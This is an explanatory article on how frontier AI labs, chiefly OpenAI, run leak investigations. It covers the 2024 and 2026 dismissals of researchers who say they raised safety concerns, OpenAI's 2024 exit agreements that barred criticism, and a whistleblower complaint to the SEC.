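# Leak investigations at frontier AI labs and the treatment of employees who raise safety concerns

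## What a leak investigation at an AI lab protects and how it works

A leak investigation is a company's inquiry into who gave its confidential information to someone not authorized to have it. Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, run these inquiries much as other technology firms do, usually through their security or legal staff. The labs' inquiries have become a matter of public dispute because some dismissed employees say they were punished for raising safety or security concerns. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking in April 2024 and, after another leak investigation, three more around the start of October 2026. Several of the five make that claim, which OpenAI denies.

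An employee who emails an internal research document to someone outside the company may be selling its methods to a rival, or may have picked the wrong address. Researchers also send drafts to friends at other institutions for comment, a habit many of them bring from university. Or the document may describe a danger that the employee thinks managers have ignored, and the recipient may be a regulator. The mail server's log records the sender, recipient, file and time, but not the reason for sending it. An investigator has to work that out, and the investigator's employer may have an interest in the answer.

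### What the labs guard

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for its training and can try to remove the developer's safeguards. Labs also guard their algorithmic methods (techniques for getting more ability out of the same chips and data), their architectures (the internal designs of the models), and their product plans, including release dates and unannounced models.

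The weights of a large model fill a very large file, so a lab can restrict access to the machines that hold it and watch for bulk copying. But a method may fit in one chat message, or in the memory of an engineer who moves to a rival. Engineers in this industry change jobs often, as Wall Street Journal reporters noted in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* (October 2026), and OpenAI and Apple have gone to court over claims that poached staff took confidential files with them.

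Labs also worry about foreign governments. OpenAI has trained its staff with a story about a spy who takes his own child to a San Francisco playground and chats with an OpenAI parent about work. When FBI director Kash Patel announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with planting a recording device, he called protecting AI secrets one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors in the filing before its November 2026 stock-market listing that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities. In the same filing, it warned that competitors and state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they join (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

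Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described weak protection of its secrets in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report of November 2026. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI answered that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one contains no model weights. The same five people said that staff had been warning the company's leaders and board about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Critics inside a lab therefore do not always want more openness, and some have asked for tighter secrecy than management wanted to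 pay for.

A leak investigation can address only some of a lab's losses, because some theft needs no insider. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that China-based companies were using distillation against American models. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes distillation as capturing a model's outputs to train a different model on them, which an outsider with an ordinary account can do.

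In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, published a report on securing model weights that graded defences on five levels by the attackers they could hold off. Its picture of the labs is now out of date, but the scale is still used. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary of June 2026, put the frontier companies at roughly level three, a standard meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not nation-states. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (December 2026) said security reviews had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three, though it relayed the finding second-hand and without the reviewers' reasons. If the finding is right, the two labs may fall short on insiders too, since level three includes stopping them.

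### Who received it, and what it contained

Whether a disclosure is a theft or a warning depends mostly on who received it and what it contained. The table uses "leak" in its ordinary sense, a disclosure of confidential information to someone without permission to have it. The law sometimes forbids a company to punish a disclosure that the company's own rules call a leak.

| Recipient | Danger (a model may be unsafe) | Wrongdoing (the company broke a law or a promise) | Trade secret (weights, methods, architecture, plans) |
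|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Ordinary work | Internal report | Ordinary work, unless the manager lacks access to the project |
| Board | Internal report over the managers' heads | Internal report over the managers' heads | Usually no leak, since directors oversee the company |
| Outside evaluator | Collaboration if the company has approved it; otherwise disputed | Depends on the evaluator's mandate | Leak, unless the company has approved it |
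| Regulator | Whistleblowing | Whistleblowing, with the clearest claim to legal protection | Disputed; the law excuses some disclosures made to report lawbreaking |
| Journalist | Leak if the details are confidential, though the public may benefit | Leak if the details are confidential, though the public may benefit | Leak |
| Competitor or foreign state | Joint safety work if the company has approved it; otherwise a leak | Leak, with the motive in doubt | Theft, possibly espionage |

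The cases in the corners of the table are easy to judge. An employee who tells a manager about a dangerous test result is doing their job, and one who gives weights to a foreign government has committed a crime. Most of the difficult cases are in the row for outside evaluators, the independent organisations that test a lab's models or examine its practices. Legislators and scholars increasingly want these evaluators to see more. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that protections for whistleblowers and safe harbours for evaluators can bring out information beyond what developers choose to publish.

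Anthropic has tried to define in advance what its employees may share with outside evaluators. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, says Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems. It also told its own employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. At OpenAI, what employees may share is in dispute. Tomek Korbak, one of three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, said publicly that his bosses objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI spoke of a "breach of trust", and Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company was not more specific.

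A rule like Anthropic's works only if information about a danger and trade secrets are in separate documents, and often they are not. For example, labs watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, a practice called chain-of-thought monitoring. A new architecture might let a model do more of that reasoning without writing it down. An employee who wants to warn an evaluator about this has to describe, at least roughly, how the architecture works, so the warning belongs in both the first and last columns of the table. Removing technical details helps, but somebody still has to judge whether the remaining text reveals the design.

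### How OpenAI built up its security staff

On 9 January 2024 OpenAI advertised for an *Insider Risk Investigator*, offering $225,000 to $275,000 a year to someone who would analyse "anomalous activities", develop indicators of insider threats, investigate suspicious conduct and work with the legal and HR departments. OpenAI presented the job as part of a commitment that it and six other companies had made to the White House in July 2023 to invest in safeguards against insider threats.

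The press instead linked OpenAI's investigator job to leaks. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside* presented it as a response to staff who disclose the company's progress. In April 2024, Futurism connected it with the leaks around November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. The advertisement does not contain the word "leak". It makes one investigator responsible for insider threats, a category broad enough to include both spies and employees who talk to reporters.

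OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey from the software company Palantir in October 2024 to run information security, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency, joined its board. By the summer of 2025 the Financial Times was reporting much stricter security, and other outlets summarised its account. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* listed fingerprint scanners at the doors and computers kept offline. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* described "information tenting", under which only staff formally "read in" to a project may discuss it. OpenAI had used this system to develop its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry. City AM also reported that the system frustrated some teams and slowed their work together.

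SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) traced the faster pace to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. If so, this was distillation, which restricting information between colleagues does not prevent, so the episode explains OpenAI's alarm better than it explains the internal restrictions. In August 2025 OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as global head of corporate security. Other labs took similar steps. Constantin reported that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff, and that Meta had put its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees.

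Tenting shortens the list of suspects in a leak investigation, because fewer people know each secret. It also creates more rules that an employee can break, since talking to a colleague two desks away may now count as a disclosure.

### From the trigger to the dismissal

A leak investigation may begin with an alert from monitoring software, a colleague's report of a suspicion, or a call from the police. Often it begins with a news story. On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful while revealing less of its thinking. Within weeks, according to Mint, an OpenAI official announced internally that the company was investigating the leak.

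Investigators then go to the records. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Senior Global Security Investigator*, online by March 2026, lists logs, forensic examination of devices, interviews, access records and open sources as evidence the investigator is expected to use. Engineers write the detection rules that software uses to pick out suspicious behaviour in the logs, a task included in OpenAI's advertisement for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*. A typical rule might flag an employee who downloads far more files than usual. This works well against someone who copies thousands of documents, but badly when someone passed on a secret in conversation. Access logs are also less useful where hundreds of people could open a page, because they yield hundreds of names.

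To narrow the list, investigators look for a further connection, such as contact with the presumed recipient. Mikita Balesni, another of the three researchers, says that OpenAI's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him. Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, denies having been The Information's source. Contact is a sensible clue, but it most readily casts suspicion on employees who work with people outside the company, and at an AI lab many of those employees work on safety.

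Investigators next interview employees and examine their devices. A company can generally search the laptops it issues, but it needs the owner's consent to search a personal phone, and an employee who fears losing their job may not feel free to refuse. OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their phones and found that disappearing messages were turned on in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, on some of them. That setting is equally consistent with hiding a leak and with following what Korbak calls "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and investigators can't use the deleted messages to tell which.

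A week after the interviews, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Korbak says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him and gave the reason only verbally, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI said in a statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". An employer can reach that conclusion without establishing who gave the story to the press. OpenAI's engineering advertisement describes the job as "at-will", meaning that the company may end it without proving cause.

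Referring a leak to the police raises the standard of proof, because prosecutors have to name a crime and prove it in court. They did so in January 2026, when a jury convicted a former Google employee over stolen AI documents. If the company only dismisses the employee, it doesn't have to show its evidence to anyone unless the employee sues or a regulator asks for it.

### Who runs it, and who reads the findings

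Investigators at OpenAI belong to the security staff and work with the legal and HR departments. A later version of OpenAI's job advertisement *Insider Risk Investigator* adds that they write reports and briefings for "senior management and other stakeholders", without mentioning the board. This suggests that findings about employees go to the company's executives, though "other stakeholders" could include directors, and a job advertisement is weak evidence of how a company decides a particular case.

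Letting executives direct a leak investigation is reasonable when a file has been stolen, because they know which secrets matter and can act within hours. It goes wrong when the suspect has criticised those executives, because they then have a stake in the case they are judging. Even when the evidence is real, a leader can act unfairly by investigating one leak and ignoring another that flattered the company, or by dismissing a critic for using an unapproved app that half the office uses. The stated reason may be true and still be a pretext that hides the real one. Outsiders could test for this by comparing how the company treated other people who broke the same rule, but OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private, which protects the staff concerned but also prevents the comparison.

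An employee can have a sound safety complaint and also have leaked a model's architecture. If a company exempted every critic from investigation, spies could easily avoid scrutiny by posing as critics.

Investigators who answer only to senior management would also find it hard to investigate those managers. This matters because, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 safety policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

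## OpenAI, April 2024: the dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly for leaking information. The Information had broken the story by 12 April, citing one unnamed person, and reported that it was unclear what the two had leaked. OpenAI did not immediately answer questions from The Logic, a Canadian business site (Hemmadi, 2024, *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*).

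Most of what has come out since comes from Aschenbrenner himself. In early June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview of more than four hours in which Aschenbrenner described his dismissal, and its transcript is the main source for what happened and in what order. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi referred readers to the transcript but reminded them that it was "only Leopold's side of the story". Aschenbrenner also had a new investment firm to promote, which he discussed in the same interview.

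### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, asked him to join a video call at noon, where the board told him he was being removed. Fortune (2023) attributed this account to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who lost his post as chairman the same day and resigned a few hours later. Microsoft's chief executive quickly negotiated Altman's return, and Sutskever apologised for his part in the affair (Fortune, 2024).

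While Altman was out, nearly all the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back. Aschenbrenner did not sign, though he says he was pressured to. He says that by the Monday he too thought the board should probably go, because it had lost the employees' trust, but he objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board. He says the two most senior people who refused to sign were "Andrej and Jan", meaning the researchers Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike, who had both left OpenAI by the time of the interview.

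Aschenbrenner worked for Leike and Sutskever on the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The Information described him as an ally of Sutskever. He says OpenAI promoted him a few months before dismissing him, and that Sutskever wrote something like "We're lucky to have him" in support of the promotion. In April 2024 Sutskever still held his title but had dropped out of public view.

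Altman regained his seat on the board in March 2024, after an investigation led by the nonprofit board "exonerated him", in The Information's words. The cause of the November dispute remained contested. Former directors pointed to safety. The new directors replied in The Economist that the review had found no such cause, and that the old board's decision did not arise from concerns over the pace of AI development (summarised in Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024)).

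The two dismissals came within weeks of Altman's return to the board, and one of the men was close to the scientist who had helped remove Altman. The Decoder reported that they were dismissed "after an internal power struggle". That is the correct order of events, but it doesn't show that the struggle led to the dismissals.

### The security memo and the breach of 2023

In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets from theft by foreign actors. He shared the memo with a few colleagues and a couple of members of the leadership, and says most of them found it helpful.

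A few weeks later, Aschenbrenner says, "a major security incident occurred", and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy with him, apparently because the directors had pressed them about security. Human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says the HR official told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He concedes that he probably wasn't at his most diplomatic.

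The remark about racism is odd as Aschenbrenner tells it, but employment law may help explain it. Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to exclude people from jobs because of their nationality, so an HR official might have read a memo about Chinese spying as a slur on Chinese colleagues. Nobody has published the memo's wording, so it is unclear whether it justified that reading.

In July 2024 the public learned of a breach at OpenAI that seemed to explain the memo. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report syndicated in the Star, cited two anonymous people familiar with the incident. It reported that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details from an online forum where employees discussed the latest technologies, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its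 models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The two people also said the news made some employees afraid that China could steal the company's technology.

The same report says that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after the breach, and that he had alluded to the breach on a podcast. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, wrote that the breach "led" him to send the memo. The dates make this doubtful. Patel says Aschenbrenner had spent less than a year at the company, and Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him just before his "cliff", the date (by custom one year after joining) when an employee's first shares vest.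 If so, he joined no earlier than April 2023, about when executives told the staff about the breach, and he then wrote the memo and circulated it for some weeks before the "major security incident" he described, which would have to be a later one. A footnote in Patel's transcript supports this. It withdraws an earlier link and explains that the linked item was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant.

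So there may have been two incidents in 2023, and the one that prompted Aschenbrenner's memo to the board may still be secret. Alternatively, he may have been referring to later news about the same breach, in which case the Times was right. The difference affects how urgent the memo seems, because a warning to directors looks more urgent after a new theft than after an old one that executives had already explained to everybody.

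Aschenbrenner doesn't say whether he sent the memo to the directors before or after 17 November, when the board removed Altman. If he sent it before, managers might later have remembered it as part of a campaign, since its recipients belonged to the board that removed him. Either way, Aschenbrenner went over his managers' heads to the body that oversees them. Patel, trying out a defence of OpenAI, suggested that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the regular chain of command, then observed that the board exists to check whether OpenAI is keeping to its mission. The board's role doesn't settle whether the law protects such a memo.

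### The questioning, the search and the dismissal

In the spring of 2024 a lawyer pulled Aschenbrenner aside for a talk that, he says, "quickly turned adversarial". The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do anything the human brain can do), on how secure AGI should be, and on whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked what he had been "up to" during the board crisis, and whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company. Investigators then talked to a couple of his colleagues before telling him that OpenAI was dismissing him. They had gone through all his digital records from his time there, and "that's when they found the leak".

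If that order is right, this investigation did not start from a known leak. By Aschenbrenner's account, the investigators already suspected him and found the disclosure while searching his files. He does not say why they suspected him. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, summarising The Information, mentioned an internal investigation but not its cause. OpenAI had reason to look for leakers that winter because so much about the board crisis had reached the press, and a search for one leak can easily turn up another.

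Aschenbrenner says the leak OpenAI named was a brainstorming document about the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the path to AGI. He wrote it a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team, so in about September 2023, and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI identified the document only after he and others pressed for details. The table lists the charges as he reports them because OpenAI has not published its own list.

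| Allegation | Aschenbrenner's answer | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| He leaked the brainstorming document to three outside researchers. | Staff shared safety ideas with outsiders for feedback "all the time". He took out a reference to a future computing cluster, and the outsiders could not open a link to internal slides. | Whether managers had approved this custom or only put up with it |
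| The document contained confidential information, namely a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. | OpenAI had already published a four-year planning horizon, and Altman often says such things in public. | Whether the line gave away a company plan or only his own expectation |
| He was not forthcoming, because he did not at first say who had received the document. | He had spent one day on it more than six months earlier and had forgotten. He had shared it from his work account and hidden nothing. | What exactly the lawyer asked, and how soon he corrected himself |
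| He engaged on policy in a way OpenAI disliked, telling outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project. | He was discussing this view with many people in the field and thought it well within the company's norms. | Whether any written rule covered such talk |
| He already had a warning for sending the security memo to the board. | The security incident had made him very worried, and he thought the issue really important. | Whether the warning objected to what the memo said or to whom he sent it |

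The charge about the planning date is the easiest to examine from outside because OpenAI's goal is public. When it announced the superalignment team in July 2023, it gave itself four years, until mid-2027, to solve the problem of controlling superhuman AI. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* took this to mean that the planning timeline was already public. The goal comes close to revealing that timeline, but a deadline for solving a research problem differs from the date by which the company expects to have AGI, which would interest a competitor or an investor more. OpenAI could reasonably have treated the expected date as confidential, though it is harder to call its disclosure a serious leak if the chief executive was giving similar dates in public.

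Aschenbrenner recalls that the line also mentioned "not setting timelines for preparedness". If this means that OpenAI was planning for AGI without a timetable for being ready, the sentence OpenAI called confidential was also the document's main criticism of the company. He could not have made that criticism to outside researchers without giving at least a rough date.

Aschenbrenner says he was told in the dismissal meeting that the security memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". When Patel asked about this, he corrected himself slightly and said the reason was the warning he had received for the memo. Transformer's headline, that he was fired for taking security concerns to the board, is therefore slightly stronger than his own claim. In his account, he was disciplined over the document, and the earlier warning was why he was fired rather than warned again.

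Companies often punish a second offence more heavily than a first, but only if it came after a warning. Aschenbrenner dates the document to about September 2023 but gives no date for the warning. If he sent out the document before he was warned, OpenAI can hardly have been punishing him for ignoring the warning.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI and Altman had not commented explicitly when The Decoder covered the dismissals in April, and OpenAI did not answer Transformer's request for comment in June. In July, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI shared his commitment to building AGI safely, but "we disagree with many of the claims he has since made about our work".

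*How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, a Fortune profile (Goldman, 2025), reports that OpenAI's denial also covered the concerns Aschenbrenner took to the board, and that the company disputed his account of how he left. In October 2026, defending its dismissal of three other safety researchers, OpenAI made a broader claim, reprinted by Financial Express: "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns". Taken literally, that includes the 2024 dismissals. Jasmine Wang, one of the three, wrote that they were "not the first to be pushed out" under suspicious circumstances, but her post, as carried by The Indian Express, names no one.

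OpenAI's statements and Aschenbrenner's account may both be true. Bourgeois was talking about his concerns. If OpenAI objected to how he had circulated the memo, but not to his worry about Chinese spies, it could truthfully say that the concerns did not lead to the dismissal, even if the warning for circulating the memo did. To deny Aschenbrenner's claim, OpenAI would have to say that the warning played no part in its choice of penalty, and it has not said so in any published statement. It also hasn't said publicly what he leaked, so the only description of the document comes from Aschenbrenner, who wrote it.

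In July 2024, Morris wrote that, according to The Information, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking to journalists. This fits badly with The Information's original report, which said it was not clear what information he had leaked, and with Aschenbrenner's account, which mentions no journalists. OpenAI has not endorsed the claim either. Unless better evidence turns up, it is safer to treat the claim as a mistake.

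### Pavel Izmailov

Much less is public about Izmailov. He worked on AI models that reason through problems in steps, and had earlier spent time on the superalignment team. He and Aschenbrenner helped write the team's first paper, published in December 2023, which describes a method that might let people supervise machines smarter than themselves. The Information's single source said that OpenAI fired him for alleged leaking too. The April 2024 reports don't quote him, and OpenAI has not described what it accused him of.

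Aschenbrenner's account does not explain Izmailov's dismissal, because he speaks only about his own document and his own interview with the lawyer. OpenAI may have found two unrelated disclosures in one round of searches, even though the press reported the dismissals together. Izmailov had no reported quarrel with the leadership over security and no reported part in the board crisis, and his connection to Sutskever was the ordinary one of having worked on his team. His dismissal therefore fits better with OpenAI simply enforcing its rules on whoever had broken them than with it using leak investigations to get rid of Sutskever's friends. That counts only a little in OpenAI's favour, since nobody outside the company knows what he did.

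### Breach or pretext

Aschenbrenner does not dispute that he sent the document to three outsiders. He does not say that he asked permission, so his defence depends on such sharing having been customary. Removing the reference to the cluster shows that he was careful, but also that he knew an internal document needed checking before he shared it outside the company, and that he did the checking alone. An employer could fairly call this a breach of its rules, though perhaps a small one.

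People suspect a pretext because the breach was so small. OpenAI dismissed a recently promoted employee over a day's work that he had shared openly from his company account more than six months earlier. He had meanwhile annoyed the leadership in several ways. Besides writing the memo and not signing the letter, he says he pressed managers to keep OpenAI's public commitments and questioned whether it should build core AGI infrastructure in partnership with "authoritarian dictatorships". He complains in the interview that OpenAI never kept its promise to give the superalignment team 20% of its computing power.

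Some of Aschenbrenner's strongest-sounding evidence fits an honest investigation about as well as a dishonest one. Two of the charges concerned what he had told outsiders about AGI and the government, so the lawyer may have asked about those subjects simply to establish the facts, though the questions sound like a test of his opinions. The question about his activities during the board crisis could equally have been meant to find out who had talked to reporters that week or who had sided against Altman. The question about his team's loyalty is harder to explain innocently, because the team's loyalty has no bearing on whether one member sent out a document.

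His manner fits both explanations too. A researcher still at OpenAI told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was never afraid to "piss off the higher-ups, to a degree I found alarming". Managers who disliked him for this may have looked for a reason to dismiss him, or he may have been just as casual about the company's rules. Later events don't help much either. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and the superalignment team dissolved, which would be expected after either a purge or a months-long quarrel about resources.

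OpenAI may well have found a real breach and punished it more harshly because of the memo. That is close to what Aschenbrenner describes, and it would explain how he can admit to sharing the document and still feel wronged. The main question would then be whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone else for the same thing.

Three pieces of evidence would do much to explain why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner. The document itself would show whether the line about 2027–2028 revealed a company plan. The HR warning, if it was written, would show whether OpenAI punished him for approaching the board at all or for something narrower, such as copying confidential details into the memo. Its date would show whether he received it before he shared the document. OpenAI's treatment of other researchers who sent drafts to outsiders would show whether the custom he describes was real. If dozens of them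 did so and OpenAI dismissed only the one who had refused to sign the staff letter, it would be hard to believe that the document was the reason. If others were dismissed or warned for the same thing, his complaint would be much weaker.

None of this is public. Aschenbrenner says the few dozen former colleagues he has talked to all reacted with "that's insane", but they heard the story from him, and people who thought he deserved to be fired were less likely to say so to his face. Several researchers told Goldman for her profile that at a holiday party Aschenbrenner told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) OpenAI had. Two of them said they had overheard it themselves. Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny that the conversation happened, and Fortune says it was not connected with the dismissal. But the researchers'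 surprise suggests that staff regarded figures about computing power as off limits even in casual talk. A comparison with other employees would show whether they felt the same about a draft on safety measures.

Either side could release the warning, but OpenAI usually keeps employment matters private and is unlikely to do so. Aschenbrenner is freer to talk than many of his former colleagues because he refused to sign an exit agreement, giving up equity worth close to a million dollars. His ordinary duty of confidentiality may still prevent him from publishing the company's documents.

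## OpenAI, 2024: exit agreements that barred criticism

Unlike Aschenbrenner, most people who left OpenAI gave in to pressure and signed its exit papers, according to the news site Vox. By signing, they promised never to criticise the company.

An agreement like this can keep people quiet without any investigation, because everyone who signed it has to consider what they might lose by speaking, and many will decide to say nothing. It can also cover more than secrets. A confidentiality (or non-disclosure) clause protects information that an employee learned at work, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even when it is based on public information.

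If an exit agreement bars criticism and also forbids former employees to mention the agreement, outsiders can easily mistake their silence for satisfaction. When Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, Leike's first public message was "I resigned", and people who followed the company began guessing at the reasons. On 17 May, Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that former employees were under an agreement they could not even acknowledge.

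### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI's employees often received most of their expected pay as equity, a stake in the company that they earned, or "vested", in stages. OpenAI's documents made keeping vested equity conditional, though staff had assumed it was theirs to keep. Five days after Piper's article, Vox published a second one based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. The table lists the main documents.

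| Document | Who signed for OpenAI | What it meant for the leaver |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation documents of the holding company that handles equity (10 April 2023) | Sam Altman, chief executive | Vested equity vanishes unless the leaver signs a general release within 60 days. OpenAI can cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and can decide who may sell. |
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice-president of people | The leaver must sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep vested equity. |
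| Exit agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | The leaver must not criticise OpenAI or disclose the agreement, and in return keeps the equity already earned. |
| Later papers for a leaver who had refused to sign | Vox does not name a signatory | A leaver who does not sign cannot take part in future sales of equity. |

A release of claims is usually a promise not to sue an employer over past events, so a departing employee who had read only OpenAI's separation letter would not have expected a lifelong ban on criticism. The ban was in the exit agreement, which gave the employee nothing in return except equity they had already earned.

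The separation letter gave employees 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. Those employees had a week to find a lawyer and make a decision that could involve millions of dollars. When one asked for another week, an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. When the other asked for two more weeks, a representative replied, "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", and added that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

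One former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him new papers with a different threat, to exclude him from future equity sales. OpenAI was private, so its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for the company to arrange a sale, known as a tender offer. Someone excluded from every tender offer might have no way to turn equity worth millions of dollars on paper into cash.

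OpenAI's power to cancel the equity of people it dismissed also gave employees more to lose in a leak investigation. Vox did not report that OpenAI had ever used this power, but an employee under suspicion who knew of the clause had to consider that they might lose years of past earnings along with the job.

### What the executives knew

OpenAI did not answer Piper before her first article appeared. Afterwards a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told her that this was a change of policy as they understood it. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

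Even if OpenAI's claim is true, the papers could still have kept employees quiet, because a threat can work without being carried out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AGI approached, refused to sign. He confirmed publicly that this meant giving up what would probably have been a huge sum of money. He made that choice believing that OpenAI would cancel his equity, whether or not it ever formally did.

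On 18 May Altman posted an apology. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a message to employees that was leaked to Vox, Kwon said the provision dated from 2019 and the team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay.

Four days later, Vox published documents that the executives had signed. Gizmodo thought they suggested that Altman did know, while Vox wrote more cautiously that they "complicate" the executives' claim of ignorance. The cautious reading seems right for Altman, because chief executives often sign long legal documents without studying every clause. His signature shows only that he could have known. This excuse is weaker for Kwon, because the separation letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence. Vox asked OpenAI how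 the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon did not answer the question, but said the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem. It is also unclear who authorised the threat about tender offers.

### How OpenAI released its former staff

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also releasing most of them from their promises not to criticise it and removing the clause from its exit paperwork. The message seems to cover people like Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign. But Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* reported at the time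 that it was unclear whether a former employee who said they had lost their equity by refusing would get it back.

OpenAI did not release former employees from mutual clauses, in which the company and the employee each promise not to criticise the other. The people with such clauses are probably mostly senior staff who had the bargaining power to ask for something in return, and they may know the most. Outsiders also had trouble checking how many people were still bound, because the agreement might have barred those people from mentioning it. A former employee's silence could mean that they were still under the ban or that they had nothing to say.

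A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. That would reassure someone who had joined a competitor, but OpenAI didn't promise that every former employee could sell, and the statement didn't cover those who had refused to sign the exit agreement or had criticised the company.

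### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 the dispute reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reported that a lawyer for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers had written to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, and that the letter became public on 13 July. The Washington Post had obtained the complaint from a source in Congress.

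The whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto, listed the objections in a press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The firm said that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. It said employees also had to keep the agreements confidential and waive the payments that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers. The firm wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current employees about their right to report.

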